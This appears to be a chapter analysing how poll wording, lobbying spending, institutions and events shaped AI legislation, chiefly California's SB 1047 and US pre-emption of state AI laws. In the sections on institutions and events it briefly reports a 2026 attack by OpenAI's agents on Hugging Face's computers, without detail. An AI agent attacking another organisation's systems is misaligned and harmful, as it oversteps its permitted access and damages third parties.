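Both sides of the pre-emption fight claimed public support and had polls to back it up. The same thing had happened in 2024 with SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on very large AI models. Within ten weeks, pollsters put support for it anywhere from 28 to 78 per cent. A poll question can work like a small question frame, because the pollster chooses which facts, costs and answers people consider. Few voters follow state bills closely, so the question was probably most of what many of them knew about SB 1047.

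### Three questions about one bill

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for rules against catastrophic risks from AI, polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July 2024. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the wording. A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, promoted a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), by one of the firm's partners, includes the questions. In September the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a third poll with Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who later proposed regulating companies instead of models. The institute published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

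| | Institute, 9 July | Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Institute and Dean Ball, 13–14 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the bill would do | Make developers of advanced AI run safety tests, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop models; small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following officials' orders | Make developers of large models adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
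| Argument for | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Red tape would harm innovation, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest; supporters are fearmongering | Companies might leave, taking investment and jobs | Harm to open-source AI could concentrate power in the industry |
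| Sample and margin of error | 1,000, ±5.2 points | 1,005, ±3.09 points | 1,018, ±3.5 points |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

The Chamber's question was wrong about who would pay. The bill applied only above its $100 million threshold and capped fines at 10% of a model's training cost, or 30% for repeat violations, so a company facing a fine of tens of millions could not have been small. The phrase about orders from "state bureaucrats" was also misleading, because developers would have written their own safety protocols and the attorney general would have had to go to court to get a penalty.

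The clause about an agency had more basis. On 4 and 5 August the AI Policy Institute was still asking voters whether to keep the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, according to its *Poll*. The Assembly dropped the division only after Bold Decision had finished its interviews. But the division would have overseen compliance with safety requirements, which is much less than deciding how companies can develop AI.

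The question also never said what the bill was for. It did not mention safety tests or catastrophes, so voters heard about the bill's costs but not its purpose. Just before asking it, Bold Decision told voters that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years. The state had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so this was an extraordinary forecast to present as an expert estimate.

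The institute's July question was fairer, but it also favored the institute's side. Hardly anyone thinks that a company should skip "appropriate precautions", and the question did not mention the new division or what testing would cost. It described opponents as accusing the other side of fearmongering, which makes them sound bad-tempered. It also left out the $100 million threshold, although this probably hurt the bill, because voters heard that small developers would suffer most but not that the bill exempted them.

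The institute's later questions show that some of the support was soft. When asked how their state legislators should vote, 47 per cent of the same people chose yes, 15 per cent chose no and 38 per cent were not sure. When asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, 60 per cent chose "just right", but that question had no "not sure" option, so people with no settled view had to pick one of the three.

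Colson and Ball's question described the bill's machinery more fully than either of the others. It is still not perfect, because it omitted the threshold and used Ball's argument about concentrated power, which may worry experts more than voters. In later questions, support for the bill's side fell as opponents' case grew:

| What the joint poll asked | For the bill | Against | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
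| Do you support the bill? | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Which side's arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Which side do you agree with, given these supporters and critics? | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

The last question named Elon Musk and the *Los Angeles Times* among the supporters, and Nancy Pelosi and many startups among the critics. The same people answered all three questions over the same two days, so neither a new sample nor a news story explains the fall. However, the pollsters changed the task as well as the information, since agreeing with a side is not quite the same as supporting a bill.

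### What else could explain the gap?

A margin of error covers only the chance involved in who happens to answer. For the difference between two separate polls, the margins combine like this:

√(3.09² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.7 points

Support differed by 34 points between the August and September polls, too large a gap for chance to explain. A change of opinion is also unlikely, because the institute's poll of 4 and 5 August found 65 per cent in support and 25 per cent opposed only four days before Bold Decision started its interviews.

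The polls still don't isolate the effect of wording. Legislators amended the bill in the second half of August. Each pollster used its own online panels and weighting method, and Bold Decision offered "neutral" where the institute offered "not sure". The preceding questions also differed. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have had to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question on the same day.

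Other polls suggest that the Chamber's result was an outlier. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77 per cent support in May. In September, the Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), commissioned by a group tied to another sponsor, surveyed 1,136 voters nationwide without presenting any argument against the bill, and found 78 per cent in favour and 12 per cent against. USC's *State poll* (2024), which three California universities ran that month, found that 56.9 per cent of 1,685 likely voters supported the bill and 14.7 per cent opposed it. The press release does not give the question's wording, but the universities were not campaigning on the bill. Together, the polls suggest that a majority of Californians liked the idea of the bill, and that hearing the case against it lowered support by perhaps 10 or 20 points.

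### One national policy or fifty?

Pollsters asked about pre-emption in several ways in 2025, sometimes only days apart.

In May, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group leading a coalition against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, polled 1,022 voters with the firm Echelon Insights. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59 per cent opposed putting the ban in the budget bill. But 81 per cent agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement was leading, and it raised opposition to the ban among Republicans from 50 to 78 per cent.

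TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, got a very different result in June by offering a different choice. In its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71 per cent of 2,065 voters preferred "a single national development policy" on AI, and 29 per cent preferred 50 states mandating their own. Voters could not choose a national law that states could add to, nor could they answer "don't know", as 22 per cent had on the previous question. The pollster then asked nine more questions, most of them about the trouble that differing state laws would cause. When it repeated the original question, support for a single policy rose to 76 per cent.

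The same month, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the ban, asked 763 voters about the ban itself. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55 per cent opposed it, 18 per cent supported it and 27 per cent were unsure. A voter could consistently give the majority answer in both polls, because the ban came with no national policy and TechNet had therefore measured support for something that Congress was not considering.

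In late November the two approaches came even closer together in time:

| Poll | Choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TechNet, 22–24 November | A single national policy on AI development | 75% wanted one |
| Demand Progress, 24–25 November | May states make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no |
| Demand Progress | A national minimum that states can exceed, or one standard that they cannot? | 53% minimum, 34% one standard |
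| Demand Progress | If a federal standard passed, should states still be able to add rules? | 56% yes, 31% no |

The TechNet figure is from TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025). The others are from *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters conducted for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Demand Progress also primed its respondents by first asking whether they trusted AI companies and whether those companies had too much influence. Its last question is still informative, because it began with the best argument for pre-emption, that a federal standard would require major companies to be transparent, and support for blocking the states did not rise. However, about 800 people had dropped out or skipped questions by then, and those who remained may have cared more about the subject.

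Naming a politician seems to have mattered more. Asked simply about a bill to stop state AI laws, 57 per cent of Democrats said states should be allowed to make them. When the question described the bill as a proposal from Trump and some Republicans, 71 per cent of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose it. The two questions are not identical, but the party label probably explains some of the difference.

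The answer also depends on whether Congress acts, since people can prefer federal leadership on AI and still want states to regulate in the meantime. In the Bold Decision poll, Californians preferred federal to state policies on AI by 51 to 25 per cent. A month later, in the poll Dean Ball helped write, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 per cent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. In a national survey in early 2026 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 52 per cent favoured federal leadership and 65 per cent thought the government had regulated AI too little.

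### Safety against innovation

Researchers have also varied the content of proposals under more controlled conditions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries that used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had one of two purposes (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), one of two authors (government or technology firms) and one of two levels (national or international), which makes eight possible versions:

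2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The experiment randomly assigned the features each person saw, so a feature that people chose more often must itself have attracted them. Respondents preferred safety to innovation. But the safety option mentioned "people's safety against AI harms", while the other mentioned only "technological innovation in AI" and no benefit to anyone, such as a new medicine. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of which phrase people prefer than of how they would weigh a real trade-off.

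The polling company Change Research included such a tradeoff in its question. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 voters the company polled in April 2026 wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. It had found a similar result a year earlier. Among Republicans, supporters of stricter rules still outnumbered opponents. The argument that dominated Cruz's 2025 hearing thus seems to have influenced Congress more than voters.

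### From the poll to the press release

The California Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before it had published the full question. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained the wording for The American Prospect, and the Chamber posted it later the same day. A spokeswoman for the Chamber said the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A true push poll spreads claims to huge numbers of voters under the pretence of a survey, whereas Bold Decision interviewed only 1,005 people. Most of the persuasion came after the interviews, when the figures circulated without the question.

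Rosenblatt wrote in his summary that voters had expressed "great concern" that laws like SB 1047 could harm jobs and innovation, but none of the five questions he printed asked whether they had that concern. The pollster had told voters about the possible harm and then counted their opposition to the bill as proof that they feared it.

Supporters of the bill also exaggerated. The AI Policy Institute described the 59 per cent support it found as an "overwhelming majority" in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, used similar words in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The 59 per cent figure had a margin of error of 5.2 points, so true support could have been as low as 54 per cent, although opponents were clearly far fewer.

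In the pre-emption fight, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, wrote that 76 per cent of voters wanted a single national policy (Moore, 2025). That figure came from the end of the survey, after questions about the drawbacks of state laws. Before those questions, it was 71 per cent. On the other side, Common Sense Media's chief executive relied on the 59 per cent figure when he said of the ban that "the American people hate it".

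Some groups used polls to target individual legislators. On 4 June 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan released their pre-emption draft, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) published surveys from both of their districts and said they showed widespread opposition to the draft. The group had polled Obernolte's district three weeks earlier, so the 866 respondents there could not have read the draft.

### A fairer question

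The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation offers a good model. Before it asks people for a verdict, it gives them a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides have checked. In August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about AI systems that make important decisions, such as on hiring and health care. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59 to 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, and 77 to 84 per cent the arguments for it. In the end, 79 per cent wanted a government test before such systems could be used.

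A campaigner could have asked only whether excessive caution would hurt innovation, and accurately reported that most Americans found this convincing. People often accept both sides' arguments and still prefer one policy, so a poll that presents one argument measures little more than whether that argument sounds reasonable. A drawback of the Maryland method is that it shows what people think after a briefing most voters never get. Its sample came from volunteer online panels, and only 7.9 per cent of those invited took part.

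Small choices about layout matter too. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), half the respondents see the answers from "very positive" to "very negative" and half see them in reverse, so that people who tend to pick the first option don't skew the total. Many questions list "not sure" as an answer, and Pew varies the order of its questions about trust in the government and in companies.

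Trying to write neutral questions does not guarantee that they are neutral. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to do so for the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against pre-emption. They found that 62 per cent of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. As evidence of neutrality, they cited respondents who complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But people who comment at the end of a survey are unlikely to be typical, and asking opponents to review the questions beforehand would have been a better check.

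To ask fairly about SB 1047, a pollster would have told respondents that the bill applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, required them to test it for its ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and let the state seek fines in court. Opponents would have written a sentence about costs, open-source developers and companies leaving the state, and supporters would have written one about weapons and cyberattacks. Half the sample would have read the opponents' sentence first. Everyone could have answered "not sure", and the pollster would have published the wording with the result.

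## Did frames decide the outcomes, or did money, institutions and events?

Researchers can't test a question frame on a legislature the way pollsters can, by putting different questions to two halves of a sample. In 2021 the European Commission asked how risky each use of AI was, but nobody can compare the resulting law with the one that would have come from asking who should pay when AI harms someone. Any claim that a question frame mattered therefore depends on a guess about a debate that never took place. Companies may instead have paid for the result, institutions may have allowed no other, or a sudden event may have forced legislators to act.

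### Testing a cause that nobody can rerun

Process tracing is one substitute for an experiment. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence. The researcher searches a single case for traces that one explanation predicts and the others do not. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a stable dog stays silent on the night a racehorse disappears, and Holmes concludes that the dog knew the intruder. The silence is a clue only because dogs usually bark at strangers. Similarly, a missing clause is a clue only if there was some reason to expect one.

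Political scientists sort such evidence by how much it can prove:

- A straw in the wind fits the explanation but would fit others too, as when company executives fill the witness table at a hearing.
- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive. If a frame kept an issue out of a bill, people must have been using the frame before the issue dropped out.
- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, although its absence does not refute it. A drafter's note that gives the frame as the reason for an omission would count.
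- Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that it is rarely available, and the history of AI law offers none.

The nearest thing to a smoking gun is the Slovenian presidency's draft of the EU's AI Act, which freed general-purpose systems from duties on the ground that they had no intended purpose. Even that is weaker than it looks, because officials who have other motives still give respectable reasons. Suppose an investigator starts out undecided. She thinks officials would write such a sentence 60 per cent of the time if the question about uses was the real cause, and 20 per cent of the time if they were really giving way to lobbyists:

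0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3

The odds move from even to 3 to 1, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. The inputs are invented, but with any plausible inputs the sentence raises the probability without settling the matter.

The other substitute is to compare cases that are alike in almost everything except the suspected cause. Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and signed Wiener's SB 53, although both bills used the same compute threshold. Because the question was the same for both bills, it cannot explain why only one became law. The lighter duties in SB 53 are a much better explanation.

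The same method can also produce evidence that the frame mattered. Over a few days at the end of June 2025, the Senate's rules and the companies' lobbying budgets hardly changed, but the argument over the moratorium on state AI laws shifted from the nuisance of complying with 50 sets of rules to the loss of protection for children and performers. The Senate then rejected the moratorium. There are few cleaner comparisons in AI law, though some senators had opposed the moratorium for weeks and others were worried about broadband money.

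### Did money decide?

The fullest account of lobbying on the AI Act is *Byte by byte*, published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory shortly before the final deal in December 2023. By mid-October that year, members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI. Of these, 185 (67 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 per cent in the previous four years, and about a tenth were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

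The busiest month for lobbying in the Parliament was March 2023, when its two lead negotiators proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The Parliament later settled on separate, lighter duties for foundation models, and Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. The timing fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because companies ask for meetings when something threatens them, whether or not the meetings work. There was also a case against the proposal on its merits. The German conservative Axel Voss said it would label many harmless activities high-risk.

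According to the minutes of a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft told the Commission that rules should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". OpenAI had argued the same thing just before it released ChatGPT. Eight months after the Microsoft meeting, France, Germany and Italy used nearly the same words against binding rules for foundation models. Companies evidently helped to spread the argument, but they did not invent it, since the Commission had built its 2021 proposal around uses of AI. Officials had chosen this framing for their own reasons, and the firms that benefited had the staff to keep repeating it. Meta, for example, sent governments a 134-page table in the format the negotiators used, with its own suggestions in the column reserved for the agreed text.

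The lobbying had mixed results. Companies won the right to judge for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list posed a significant risk, although more than a hundred civil society groups objected and the Parliament's lawyers warned against it. Google, Microsoft and Meta also wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the final Act still requires a summary of training content. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping requirements off foundation models, but weeks later negotiators agreed on binding ones. In this case, lobbying did more to soften particular duties than to keep a subject out of the law.

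*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that results in policy against the public interest, so heavy lobbying alone does not qualify. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy such as lobbying and four for donations and gifts. In one of the paper's examples, a company presents regulation as a choice between controlling the users of AI and controlling its producers, so that nobody considers regulating the company as a whole.

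That makes question frames part of industry influence as well as a competing explanation for the outcomes. The interviews are still weak evidence that framing affected outcomes, because Wei and colleagues showed the experts a list of mechanisms and asked which were relevant. An expert can recognise a tactic without having seen it change a law. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

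Writers on capture also disagree about what the companies want. Most of the experts feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three mentioned rules that would shut out competitors. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that large companies had no need to capture the rules because they had originated them. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators in a hurry will depend on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counters that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would also press an AI regulator to protect them. The charge of capture explains nothing if strict and lax laws both count as proof of it, so anyone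 who makes it should be able to say which company wanted which clause.

Written comments to federal agencies are one channel of influence that can be checked directly. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues also report a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

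But an agency chooses its questions before it invites comments. When the Commerce Department asked for advice on open-weight models in 2024, a commenter could cite many papers on who owns the computing power, but that would not make ownership the subject of the inquiry. The study is therefore evidence against one theory of capture, but it provides little evidence about who sets the question.

### What the money of 2025 and 2026 bought

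AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

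Most of the growth in AI lobbying came after Congress had started arguing about pre-emption and the race with China, so it cannot have created those debates and looks more like a response to them. The companies also disagree with one another, and Anthropic has supported stricter rules than most of its rivals. In the first half of 2026 it nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and passed OpenAI, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

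Election money followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By June 2026, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups stressing innovation had spent $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

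The two networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. The spending against Bores may have contributed to his loss, but it did not keep AI safety out of the race, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on it.

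Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the strongest case for the influence of money. The group, which campaigns for limits on election spending, counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders before the midterms and argued that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. Its evidence mostly covers spending, not its effects. The networks' win rates are a poor measure of those effects, because a fund can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also took few risks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election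 races by late October.

Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats win Congress. The donors had focused on who should regulate AI models, while many voters wanted to know who would pay for the electricity. The spending may have hurt the donors, since it made AI a more visible issue, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed.

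One election is a small sample, and a donor can benefit even if its candidate loses. A senator who has watched an opponent's campaign receive $10 million may quietly avoid a subject. That would be a non-decision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described, and spending records alone could not reveal it.

### Did institutions decide first?

EU institutions had settled some questions before anyone argued about AI. The EU's power to pass the AI Act came mainly from its common market, so a law about products was the natural result. Military AI was outside the Act from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory criticises this gap, but the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so keeping weapons out did not depend on framing. Liability went into a separate proposal partly because the Commission's justice department handles it, while its digital department wrote the AI Act.

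American committees also shape the questions their members ask. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley sat on a Judiciary subcommittee and asked why people could not simply sue AI companies. In September 2026 he planned an investigation by a subcommittee on disaster management, and sent Sam Altman 16 questions about an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face's computers. The attack had given him a new subject, so the committee explains only part of the change in his questions.

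In an effort led by Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, House Democrats have considered a select committee that could take up AI as a whole and compel testimony. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), one obstacle may be Democrats on the committees that already oversee some part of AI. A member whose committee oversees AI in banking, for example, has a reason to keep asking about banks.

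Institutions also decide who can take part once the question is technical. An anonymous participant in European standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work takes hours every week, which most campaign groups cannot spare. A large company might have one employee on a committee and pay six or seven consultants who don't have to name their clients. Even if the question of what counts as adequate human oversight were fair, the people with time to answer it would still mostly come from industry.

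Institutions explain how these debates started better than how they later changed. The EU's legal powers were the same in 2021 as in 2026, so they cannot explain why, in that time, the AI Act gained a chapter on general-purpose models, a right to an explanation and a ban on software that makes sexual deepfakes. Officials' remits are also often based on earlier frames that became rules. Legislators once decided whether AI in hiring was a matter of product safety or of civil rights, and the officials now responsible for it work within that decision.

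### Did events force the issue?

Rules on foundation models were on the European agenda before ChatGPT. France had proposed such rules in May 2022, and members of the European Parliament were debating them that summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within seven months the Parliament had voted for rules of this kind. The launch made the subject urgent, and it made the exemption of general-purpose systems look absurd to people who had never read the draft law.

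In the United States, the same chatbot led to six Senate hearings on AI oversight but no law. The difference is that the EU was already working on a bill, with a partly drafted article on general-purpose systems, while US lawmakers had only ideas. This supports Kingdon's point that a focusing event achieves little without a ready remedy.

The incidents of 2026 were more alarming than a new chatbot, and they moved Congress further. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, took part in Cruz and Klobuchar's talks on a safety bill. LaCasse reports, citing people who knew of the talks, that the main spur was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and public warning in September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The delay may mean little, since Congress is away for most of August. But senators may also not have seen an attack on a software company's servers as their problem until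 someone explained what it meant.

The incidents did not determine the remedy either. Drawing on the same few months of news, Hawley wanted an investigation, Lieu wanted developers to be able to shut models down, Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI urged Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory national safety requirements. Congress had passed no such law by the November elections.

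Newsom signed two California bills that legislators had introduced in early 2025, more than a year before the incidents. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Outside checks on developers, which had been part of SB 1047 but were dropped from SB 53, returned less than two years after the SB 1047 veto. The new laws did not bring back SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

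### The main cases side by side

| Case | Question | Who put it | What it left out | Did that return? | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington State, 2020 | On what conditions may agencies use facial recognition? | Senator Joe Nguyen, Microsoft | A ban or moratorium | Yes, in King County in 2021 | Microsoft had a ready-made law to offer |
| US Senate hearings, 2023 | License the model or regulate the use? | OpenAI, IBM | Energy; firm proposals on jobs and market power | Jobs in a 2025 bill; energy in local votes in 2026 | The subcommittee could not create a regulator |
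| EU AI Act, 2021 | How risky is each use? | European Commission | General-purpose models, individual rights, liability | Models from 2022; some rights in 2024; liability only in part | The EU's legal powers concern the common market |
| UK white paper, 2023 | How can rules support innovation? | Conservative ministers | Copyright, computing power, sustainability | Copyright in 2025, without a binding rule | Ministers already preferred light regulation |
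| US inquiry into open weights, 2023–24 | Are open weights too risky to publish? | President Biden | Training data, ownership of computing power | Mostly not | Open models had shown little added danger so far |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | How large is the model? | Scott Wiener and three sponsors | Discrimination, small dangerous models | Discrimination in 2025 agency rules; small models not | Industry opposed SB 1047 and the bill on discrimination |
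| US moratorium, 2025 | Who should regulate? | Ted Cruz, large technology companies | A federal standard; protection for children, performers and workers | Children and performers within weeks; workers not | Senators feared for broadband money |
| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025 | How can the AI Act be simpler? | European Commission | Sexual deepfakes | Yes, within five months | The scandal over the chatbot Grok |

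These cases rule out the strongest claims about frames. A well-funded question can lose, as the question about 50 state rulebooks did by 99 votes to 1, even though Microsoft, Meta and the White House supported it. A popular question can lead to no law, as licensing did in 2023. Issues that a frame leaves out often return quickly. General-purpose models were back in the AI Act's text six months after Slovenia had exempted them, and California's Civil Rights Council brought in rules on hiring software 13 months after AB 2930 failed.

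The column on returns is probably too encouraging. Omissions are easiest to notice when somebody later complains about them, so a list like this favours issues that came back. None of these measures has a clause on the pay or mental health of the people who label data for AI companies, and no campaign was strong enough to force one. An issue can also return in a weaker form, as copyright did in Britain, where authors received reports instead of the disclosure they had asked for.

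### In defence of narrow questions

A legislator could accept all of this and still prefer a narrow question. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites, and Congress has floor time for very few of them. A narrow bill also draws less opposition. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which covered most uses of personal data and would have made large companies assess their algorithms for harm, including discrimination. Because the bill was so broad, Congress also had to settle whether people could sue and whether it would override California's law. It never reached a vote in the full House. The Take It Down Act, which dealt only with sexual images, became law in 2025.

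Narrow questions also improve the argument. Lindsey Graham got straight answers about licensing because he asked only about that. A hearing on everything that might go wrong with AI lets each witness choose the part that suits them. A bill's author can also reasonably say, as Wiener did, that one law need not address every harm. But narrowing a bill doesn't guarantee that it will pass. AB 2930 failed even after amendments had cut it back mainly to employment.

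Narrowing the question is fair to the people it leaves out only if they can turn to another venue that has the power to help them, is open to them, and still exists when they need it. California's job applicants had the Civil Rights Council, which already had jurisdiction over discrimination at work. Europeans injured by AI had the prospect of such a venue until the Commission withdrew its liability proposal. In May 2023 American workers had nowhere obvious to take a general complaint about automation, and the senators who sympathised with them moved on to the next subject.

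Pre-emption is the hardest kind of narrowing to defend on these grounds, because it can stop states from regulating what Congress leaves out. Congress may have good reasons to write a law only about frontier models. But under the House moratorium, a Denver tenant rejected by a landlord's software would have lost the protection of Colorado's AI law for ten years, and Congress had offered no federal protection to replace it.
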